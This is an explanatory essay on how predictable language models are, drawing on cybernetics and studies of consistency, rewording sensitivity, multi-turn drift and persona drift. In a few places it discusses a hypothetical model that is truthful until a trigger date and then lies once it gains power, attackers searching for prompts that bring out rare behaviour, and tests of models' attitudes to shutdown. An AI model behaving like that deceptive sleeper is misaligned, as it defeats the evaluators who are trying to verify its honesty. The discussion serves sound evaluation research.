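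The students' difficulty was that they could not see the box's internal state. An observer may not even know how many states a box has. However long a box has behaved in one way, it could next enter a state in which it behaves differently. Marcus Arvan's imaginary model, which tells the truth until a certain date and lies from then on, poses the same problem. But the problem doesn't require a vast number of inputs or outputs. A box with one button and one lamp could count the presses and light the lamp only on the thousandth.

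In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby defines the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it, which depends on the observer. A signaller with two flags, each of which can point in eight directions, can make 64 signals, but someone too far away to tell the flags apart can distinguish only 36. The number of different answers a language model can give likewise depends on which differences the observer distinguishes.

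A constraint, in Ashby's terms, is anything that makes the actual variety smaller than it might have been. A traffic light with three lamps could show eight combinations but shows only four. Prediction depends on constraints. An aircraft could be at any of countless points in the sky a few seconds from now, but an anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of it because it cannot jump from one place to another or change direction instantly. Ashby writes that the aircraft's position is always somewhat constrained, and "it is to just this extent that a predictor can be useful". A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly the possibilities are constrained, which cannot be inferred from their number alone.

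### The conversation as an internal state

A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so it gives the same next-token distribution for the same full input, apart from rounding errors. In this respect it is a trivial machine. It looks less trivial to a user who considers only the latest message, because the reply to "Go on" depends on everything before it. The conversation acts as an internal state that changes with each new message and reply.

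*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The state is the text in the model's context window, which is the largest amount of text it can read at once. Each step adds a token to the end, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

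To show the whole chain, the team trained a tiny model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. It had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, so they could prompt it with every possible string and write down its complete table of probabilities. The same table for GPT-3 would have about 10^9,632 nonzero entries.

A conversation is text that people can read, copy and restore, unlike the hidden state in Ashby's box. Starting a new chat resets the machine, and pasting in an old conversation returns it to an earlier state. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) note in *From intelligence to autopoiesis* that a model can refer to its own earlier text only because that text comes back to it as input.

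Users of a commercial service may not see the whole state, because the company can add its own instructions or notes from earlier chats. This puts them partly in the position of Ashby's students. The company is not in that position, because it can see the model's entire input.

### A calculator, a hash and a gas

Suppose a pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers. There are about 10^16 pairs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. Yet anyone who can add can predict the calculator's answer for any pair, because one short rule covers them all.

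Knowing how a particular calculator works makes it much easier to check that it follows the rule. If it adds column by column, as people do on paper, each column handles only two digits and a possible carry, which gives 200 cases. Eight columns need at most 1,600 tests. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued more generally that confidence in a program has to come from its internal structure, and that its outward behaviour is not enough.

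Nobody can yet divide a language model into a few simple parts and check each one. Engineers can trace every multiplication, but the weights were set by training, and no designer specified what each one is for. A calculator also has more possible inputs than anyone could test, but it is easier to predict than a language model because people know its rule and its structure.

A system with only two possible outcomes can still be hard to predict. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a short string of bits that looks random. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, the last of which is 0 for "hello" and 1 for "Hello". Without doing the calculation, nobody knows how to guess this bit for a new text more reliably than by tossing a coin. Yet the function has no internal state and no randomness, so it is a trivial machine by von Foerster's definition.

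A gas has a vast number of possible arrangements but a predictable pressure. Ashby uses a gas as an example of a system too large for its observer. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Nineteenth-century physicists could not record their positions or calculate their paths, but they could calculate the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. The pressure is steady because it is the combined effect of a huge number of molecular collisions, and the random differences between them largely cancel out. In an average of N independent contributions, the typical relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a litre of air, this is less than one part in a hundred billion.

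### What number contributes at each level of detail

A large number of possibilities makes it harder to predict a model's exact text. If n texts are equally likely and the forecaster doesn't know the seed, any guess has a 1 in n chance of being right. For a 100-token answer with about 80 million effective texts, a guess would almost certainly be wrong.

But the texts are rarely equally likely, and when they aren't, even the effective number can be misleading. Suppose a model gives one particular text half the time and otherwise picks evenly from 10^16 others. Its effective number of texts is 200 million, but a forecaster who always guesses the common text will be right half the time.

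How well a forecaster can predict the meaning of a model's answer depends on how the probability is divided among the possible meanings, not on the number of possible wordings. A model that answers yes to a question half the time and no the other half is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even though it has only two answers.

A large number of requests makes rates easier to predict, as a large number of molecules does for the behavior of a gas. If 1% of requests lead to a certain kind of answer, a forecaster should expect about 100 such answers among 10,000 independent requests, give or take 10. Among a million, the forecaster should expect about 10,000, give or take 100, so the relative error is ten times smaller. Even for the last bit of a hash, the rate is predictable, since the bit will be 1 for very nearly half of a large collection of texts.

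The word "independent" matters here because people, unlike gas molecules, learn from one another. If someone posts a prompt that brings out a rare behaviour and thousands of others try it, the rate of that behaviour can jump overnight.

Zekri and colleagues built a tiny model and proved that if a sampled model of this kind keeps writing indefinitely, the share of time it spends in each state settles to fixed values that do not depend on the prompt. Their model took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 it had not settled after a million. Raising the temperature made each token harder to predict, but the long-run frequencies became predictable sooner. Randomness at one level can therefore produce regularity at another, although real answers end far too early for this result to be of direct use.

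### Whether the only way to predict a model is to run it

The third premise therefore fails as stated, but a defender could restate it without relying on the number of possibilities. Perhaps a language model is unpredictable because running it is the fastest way to find out what it will write. Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility, and hash functions seem to have it.

People can predict some of a language model's answers without running the model. For example, most people can predict that a good assistant will name Paris as the capital of France. But nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting the exact wording of a long answer.

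A stronger version of the argument relies on proofs that no computer can solve certain problems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Von Foerster compares identifying a non-trivial machine to this problem, but he doesn't prove that the two problems are the same, and his calculations all concern finite machines.

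Turing's proof depends on programs that can use unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed context window and a maximum answer length is finite, and Zekri and colleagues point out that its possible inputs and outputs could in principle be listed in full. A long enough search could therefore answer any yes-or-no question about the model. This shows only that prediction is possible in principle, since no computer could search through 10^9,632 transitions. The argument also does not apply to a model that can use outside software with as much storage as it needs.

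The simplest reply to both versions is that anyone with the weights and the input can easily run a language model in advance. If they also have the seed and use the same arithmetic, they will get the exact text. Without the seed, they can still sample many answers, and even a customer without the weights can do that by sending the question to the service. A copy of the model is as good as the original for this purpose, whereas a weather forecaster has no second atmosphere to run ahead of the real one.

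The forecaster usually does not know what the input will be. Nobody knows exactly what people will type next month, or what will be on the web pages a model reads during a task. This uncertainty comes from the world outside the model, so better mathematics would not remove it.

Running the model also cannot settle questions about all inputs, such as whether any prompt would make it explain how to build a particular weapon. Similarly, a computer can hash a text in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen 256-bit hash. Searching for a prompt can be easier, as the players of AI Dungeon showed, but a failed search does not prove that no such prompt exists.

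### Whether testing a tiny share of inputs is useless

The premise could also rest on how little of a model's behaviour anyone can test. A million tests would cover one part in 10^494 of the possible 100-token prompts, and a million times as many would still cover almost none of them.

The same reasoning would imply that language models cannot learn. Zekri and colleagues contrast the 5 × 10^11 tokens in GPT-3's training data with the model's 10^9,632 possible transitions. The training data contained a negligible share of the sequences GPT-3 might have to continue, but the model could still write sensible continuations of sentences that nobody had written before. This was possible because language is full of regularities, and a small sample can be very informative about the rest if the rest follows the same patterns.

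The share of possible inputs tested hardly matters when estimating how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. A random sample of a thousand voters gives a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has a million voters or a billion. Similarly, a thousand requests chosen at random from those people really send can give a rough estimate of this rate. Most of the 10^500 possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever send, so they don't need to be tested. But the test requests must resemble the real ones for the estimate to be reliable.

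An observer can predict a large language model's answer to a particular untested request only if the model treats similar requests similarly, which is a form of what Ashby calls continuity. An exercise in his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows how strong this constraint can be. Ten numbers, each between 1 and 4, can form 1,048,576 different sequences. If neighbouring numbers may differ by no more than one, only 21,892 sequences remain, or about 2%. An observer who knows one number can then rule out some values for the next.

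Language models are only partly regular in this sense. A model that correctly adds a thousand randomly chosen pairs of three-digit numbers will probably add the next pair correctly. But a few irrelevant words at the start of a request can change which names a model suggests. How far a test result carries over to similar requests therefore has to be measured for each kind of task and cannot be determined from the number of possible requests.

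Even when a model is mostly regular, random tests will usually miss rare exceptions. If a failure happens once in a million requests, a thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. A service that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand of these failures.

Random tests are even less reliable when people deliberately look for failures. An attacker can try thousands of prompts and refine the most promising ones. In an afternoon, they may find a prompt that almost nobody would send by accident.

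Arvan's example of a model that begins to lie on a certain date is also a rare exception, but a date is fairly easy to test. A model with fixed weights can get the date only from its input, so an evaluator can put a later date in the prompt and see whether the answers change. This works only if the evaluator thinks to try it. Arvan's model must also gain power before it lies, which would be much harder to fake convincingly.

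## Whether repeated answers agree, and what agreement tells a user

A user who doubts a model's answer can ask again. The model is consistent on a question if its answers agree, whether the user repeats the question word for word or rewords it. Agreement does not guarantee that the answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model's answers can also disagree at a steady rate, so that a forecaster knows how often the model will be right but not which answers will be right.

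### Five hundred answers about one meal

Many people with diabetes count the carbohydrates in a meal to work out their insulin dose, and some use apps in which a language model estimates the amount from a photograph. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* reports a 2026 test of four models. The blogger sent each model the same 13 photographs of food more than 500 times each, with the same prompt and the lowest randomness setting available.

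| | Typical spread of estimates | Largest gap for one photograph, in units of insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 42.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, for the median photograph. The last column converts the gap between the highest and lowest estimates into insulin, at one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate.

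The largest gap came from a photograph of a paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams. An error of that size in an insulin dose could be fatal. These were the lowest and highest of more than 500 answers, so most users would see a less extreme estimate, but an app shows only one and doesn't show whether it is typical. The test included no human estimates for comparison.

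A cheese sandwich caused a different problem. Its bread contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, according to the packet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 28 grams all 510 times, and both Gemini models also settled on about 28. A user who asked again, or who checked with another company's model, could easily have got the same wrong figure. (GPT-5.4 averaged 74 grams and varied widely.)

Claude's estimates about the sandwich were so consistent that anyone who had seen a few could have predicted the next almost to the gram. When a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a user can predict its success rate but not any single answer.

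A score of 70% on a whole test is harder to interpret. One model might have a 70% chance on every question, while another always gets the same seven questions in ten right and always fails the other three. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot tell such models apart. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, and they measure an agent's consistency on a task as

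(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first of the two models above would score 0.16 on every question, and the second would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a score that combines consistency with other qualities. High capability limits how inconsistent an agent can be, although they treat reliability as independent of capability. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its attempts must have an average consistency of at least 0.96. Success rate constrains consistency least when an agent succeeds about half the time.

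### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate steady errors from erratic ones with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

The error is the average squared distance between the answers and the truth. The bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and the variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their average.

Suppose a user asks a question ten times and scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The target is 1. If seven answers are right, the average is 0.7, so the bias is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. The seven right answers are each 0.3 from the average and the three wrong ones are each 0.7 from it, so the variance is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10, or 0.21. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.3, the share of wrong answers.

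| Right answers out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With this scoring, the last column gives the chance that a user who got a wrong answer would get a right one by asking again. For a whole test, it is the chance that a wrong answer picked at random would be right on a second attempt. That chance is 0.7 for the model with a 70% chance on every question, and zero for the one that always fails the same three questions in ten.

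The formula also applies to quantities. Claude's estimates for the sandwich were 12 grams too low on average, which gives a squared bias of 144, while their variance was less than 0.01. Almost all the error was bias, so asking again didn't help.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or it might behave erratically and pursue no goal. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means all of a model's errors are systematic, and 1 means they are all erratic.

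The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which reason at length before answering. The tasks included two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA, on advanced science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being shut down. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the programming problems, the team recorded which automatic checks the code passed and scored each check as in the table above. For multiple choice, they mainly used a version of the formula that uses the logarithms of probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

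When they sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and type of task. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, even though accuracy was about the same. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much weaker effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

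The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the data were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The team also trained tiny models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

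Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion drew strong criticism, partly because "incoherence" ordinarily means that an agent undermines its own aims. By the study's measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an almost flawless model is highly incoherent if its few errors are random. Similarly, in the table above, the model that is always wrong scores 0 and the one that is right nine times in ten scores 0.9. Critics said the measure could not show whether a powerful AI would pursue a harmful goal competently.

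One member of Hägele's team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and said the study measured only whether a model's errors are the same from one attempt to the next. Another defended the conclusion, arguing that if most of a model's errors are variance, a model that pursues a wrong goal in one attempt is less likely to pursue it in the next, which makes lasting harm less likely. The team also revised its public summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

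Another critic questioned the comparison of shorter and longer attempts. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can do so for more of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The critic disputed that the link between length and variance reveals something about the models, but not that the link exists. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

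The correlation is useful to a user whatever its cause. After a wrong answer, a second attempt is more likely to give a different answer if the model reasoned for a long time than if it reasoned briefly. But the measure describes only the errors, not how likely they are.

### Combining several answers

A user can collect several answers and take their average or the most common one. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by having o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times. When they averaged the answers in groups of E, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as expected from theory, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging 500 estimates of the sandwich would still give 28 grams. Averaging is also of little use when an agent takes an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, because the agent cannot repeat the action and average the results.

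Taking a majority vote among repeated answers makes a model more consistent, but not always more accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time. The majority of 15 answers will be right about 95% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 30% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies when a model's answer is a single sample and when it is chosen by a vote among several. They sampled 200 answers to each of a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeatedly drew from these samples and scored each draw. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy across draws. The DeepSeek models are Llama models trained on long worked solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1.

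| | One answer | Vote among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B (base model) | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 36.4 | 14.1 |

At each size, the model that reasons at length varied least. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its branching factor already being low when it reaches its final answer. The DeepSeek models had lower branching factors than ordinary assistants even when the team compared the same number of tokens from the start of each answer, so the length of the reasoning is not the whole explanation.

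This seems to contradict the finding that errors become more erratic with longer reasoning, but the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured how much a model's scores vary in total, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much of its error comes from variation. Suppose that on a test of ten questions, one model is always right on four, always wrong on three, and right half the time on the other three. A second model reasons for longer, and is always right on nine and right half the time on the last. The second model varies on only one question instead of three, so its scores are steadier. Yet variance accounts for half of its error, compared with a sixth of the first model's, because it has no steady errors left. (The numbers are invented.)

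Yang and colleagues compared different models on the same questions, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model. A model trained to reason at length could give more consistent answers than other models overall and still be least consistent on the questions it finds hardest.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether reusing the beginning of an answer could save effort. They cut off answers from the smaller DeepSeek model after 25 or 200 tokens and had the model continue differently from there. Accuracy fell substantially in both cases, so it is better to generate each answer from scratch when collecting several for a vote.

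### Rewording the question

Two users rarely ask the same thing in the same words, so consistency under rewording often matters more than consistency under repetition. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points between two formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate this sensitivity to formatting.

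Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the way researchers scored the answers. They gave seven newer models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions, which varied the wording and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, without reading what it would write. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

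The scoring method also affected which model seemed best. Under rigid scoring, the ranking of four open models changed greatly between sets of instructions, with an average correlation of 0.30 between rankings. With a language model as the judge, the correlation was 0.92. Rigid scoring worked well only on mathematics, where the software could recognise different ways of writing the same result. Since Hua and colleagues did not test Llama 2, we cannot tell from their results how much of the 76-point difference came from scoring.

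People also checked some of the answers, and their checks suggest that the average can stay steady while the results on many individual questions change. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 sets of instructions or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, it was right under some instructions and wrong under others. On GPQA, the hardest of the tests, 48% of the questions had mixed results.

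In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely by rewording the questions. A language model wrote the new versions, and the team discarded any that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test. The team put the questions to 13 models with sampling switched off. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests of factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics.

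| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy of the majority verdict across wordings | 38.4% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| Questions where these two verdicts differ | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Questions with any conflict between wordings | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |

When SimpleQA questions were reworded, accuracy barely changed, but the verdict (right, wrong or not attempted) changed for about one question in seven. The model lost some right answers and gained about as many others, while some of the changes were between a wrong answer and a refusal to guess. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed at exactly 16.9% while the verdict changed for 23% of the questions. Any measure that compares average accuracy before and after rewording, including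 the one Rabanser and colleagues use, will miss these changes.

Some of the conflicts may have other causes. Rounding and batching can change an answer even at temperature zero, and a few of the new wordings probably changed the meaning. Comparing the results with repeated runs of the original wording would show how much the rewording contributed.

Among six Qwen3 models in this study, the larger ones were more accurate and less sensitive to wording. Letting them reason at length improved both further, but considerable inconsistency remained.

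Faghih and colleagues also found that the models often failed a question in one wording but answered it correctly in another. They suggest that the models have the knowledge but do not retrieve it reliably, though repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. To help the models retrieve it, they asked them to reword each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of seven models then gave more right answers, but most of the gains were small and some came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but it declined to answer much less often, so its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which would leave a user who cannot check the answers worse off.

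Typing errors in a question seem to reduce accuracy more than careful rewording does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in several ways and recorded the worst result for each kind of change. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over the tests.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
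| Extra symbols or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it might do better in normal use. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss under the most harmful changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Rewording may hurt the models more than the small measured losses suggest, because a language model wrote the new versions and may have made the questions clearer than a person would.

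Romanou and colleagues also used a formula related to the bias-variance decomposition to separate two reasons why a model gets some answers right and others wrong. Some questions are harder than others, and the model's answers to some questions change with the wording. The wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each wording of a question only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation.

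Photographs have their own form of rewording. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, took 20 meals and used two photographs of each, which differed in the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to estimate the nutrients in each photograph 60 times. If A and B are the two photographs, the average squared difference between an estimate from A and one from B is

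(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B

The first term is the effect of changing the photograph, and the other two are the variation that remains when the photograph stays the same. GPT-5.1, the newer model, varied more overall than GPT-4o. Its answers to a single photograph were about as steady, but they changed more when the photograph changed. Repeating a request with the same photograph would not reveal this difference, so Wang and colleagues suggest combining estimates from several photographs as well as several requests. They did not know the meals' true nutrient content, so their results concern only consistency.

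Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same factual question, at least one must be wrong, and experiments on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues showed that such variation helps detect false claims. Agreement rules out only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Rewording the question is a stronger test than repeating it, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it however the user asks.

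### Guessing where a model will succeed

Few users ask the same question several times. Most use the model's stated confidence, or their experience of what it does well, to decide whether to trust an answer.

Rabanser and colleagues treat stated confidence as the test of an agent's predictability. An agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time, and its confidence should be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The models in the carbohydrate test fell far short of this. They gave a confidence score for every food they identified, but Diabettech found almost no relation between these scores and the accuracy of the estimates. Claude's estimates were off by an average of 17.3 grams when its confidence was above 0.85, and by 9.1 grams when its confidence was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a score above 0.9 for 86% of the foods.

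People's expectations can mislead them too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. They collected 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks. The judgments were regular enough for software to predict, but they often did not match where the models succeeded. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

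This can happen because people trust a better model more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rely on a weak model for only 20 questions in 100, all of them easy, and it gets 19 right. They rely on a stronger model for 80 questions, and it gets 72 right. If each right answer gains one point and each mistake loses ten, users gain 9 points with the weak model and lose 8 with the stronger one. They lose points with the stronger model, even though it can answer more of the questions, because they can't tell which ones it will get right.

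## How behaviour changes during a conversation and between versions

A user who has repeated and reworded enough questions may know how often a model gets a certain kind of question right. That knowledge can go out of date, because a model's behaviour can change during a conversation or when the company that runs the product alters something. Researchers call both kinds of change drift.

During a conversation, the weights stay the same and the input grows with every message and reply. Between versions, the calculation can change even if the user sends the same message. The company may have trained new weights, replaced the software that runs the model, or rewritten the system prompt (the instructions it places before the user's first message), often without changing the product's name.

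Behaviour can drift during a conversation or between versions regardless of how many answers are possible. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, and says yes to 90% of a set of questions when each one opens a new conversation. If it says yes to only 70% of them after an hour of chat, or after an update, a forecast of 90% will fail, although it was sound for the original conditions and there are still only two possible answers. An evaluator can test the effect of the chat by pasting it back in and asking the questions again. After an update, outsiders may no longer have the old version to compare with.

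### A task that arrives in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's success. They took 600 requests from existing tests and split each into pieces. One was a school problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting.

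A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They also tested the models on the original request and, separately, on all the pieces in a single message. The table shows the percentage of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed correctly.

| | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
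|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all the models and six kinds of task when the instructions for a task came one piece at a time. Putting the same pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main cause. The split conversations gave the models an advantage, because a model could offer several answers and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

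Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on average. The models could usually still do the task, but it became much harder to predict whether they would in a given run.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to premature answers. A model given the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 may reply "three hours" before the user mentions melting, which makes the right answer five. It then tends to build on that first answer when it should start again. Two messages were enough to produce the effect in both models the team tested for this.

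Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, cut the gap between GPT-4o's better and worse runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole request came at once. When the request was split across several messages, a gap of around 30 points remained, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero. A slight difference in an early reply, which rounding alone can cause, becomes part of the input to every later reply.

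Repeating the information recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original request and 59.1 with the pieces spread across messages. Restating everything in a final message raised this to 76.6, but users seldom know which message will be the last. Restating the earlier pieces in every message gave 65.3. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

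The experiment is harsher than ordinary use because real users don't give facts one at a time. But real users sometimes change their minds or never supply a vital detail, and the simulated user did neither. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the loss may have changed.

### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that models' drift from their instructions levelled off during a conversation rather than growing with every message. In one experiment, a model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for things that conflicted with this, such as a more conversational style or personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight, in conversations with a service agent.

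At each turn, the team compared the model's next-token distributions with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in front of it. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if the two are identical. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

where D is the current divergence. If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink and a small one to grow, and the two tendencies balance at D = −a/b. With a = 6 and b = −0.3 (invented numbers), the balance is at 20. A conversation that starts at 10 moves to 13, then to 15.1, and approaches 20 in ever smaller steps.

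Reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level. For Llama-3.1-8B playing a customer, the estimated balance fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

A negative b is weaker evidence that drift levels off than it seems, because noise can produce one. If one measurement happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, even if the underlying drift is still growing. The raw measurements are stronger evidence, since they stayed within a fairly narrow band, but they cover only short conversations. A large divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't mean that a model is wrong. A model that adds an anecdote because the user has just asked for one is arguably responding correctly. Still, a forecaster can measure and allow for drift that settles at a steady level.

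### Departures from the assistant persona

Post-training teaches a model to write as a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three open-weight models keep to that character. They told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. They averaged the activations across the roles and subtracted this average from the model's average when it responded as usual. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character.

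The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional troubles as in therapy, or pressed them on whether AI is self-aware.

The length of the conversation mattered less than its content. The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written, which itself depends on the conversation so far. Knowing that a service will handle programming questions is a better reason to expect a steady persona than knowing only that its conversations are short.

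Leaving the assistant persona did not always lead to harm. A model playing an angel was about as far from that persona as one playing a demon, but it gave fewer harmful answers. Models that stayed close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers.

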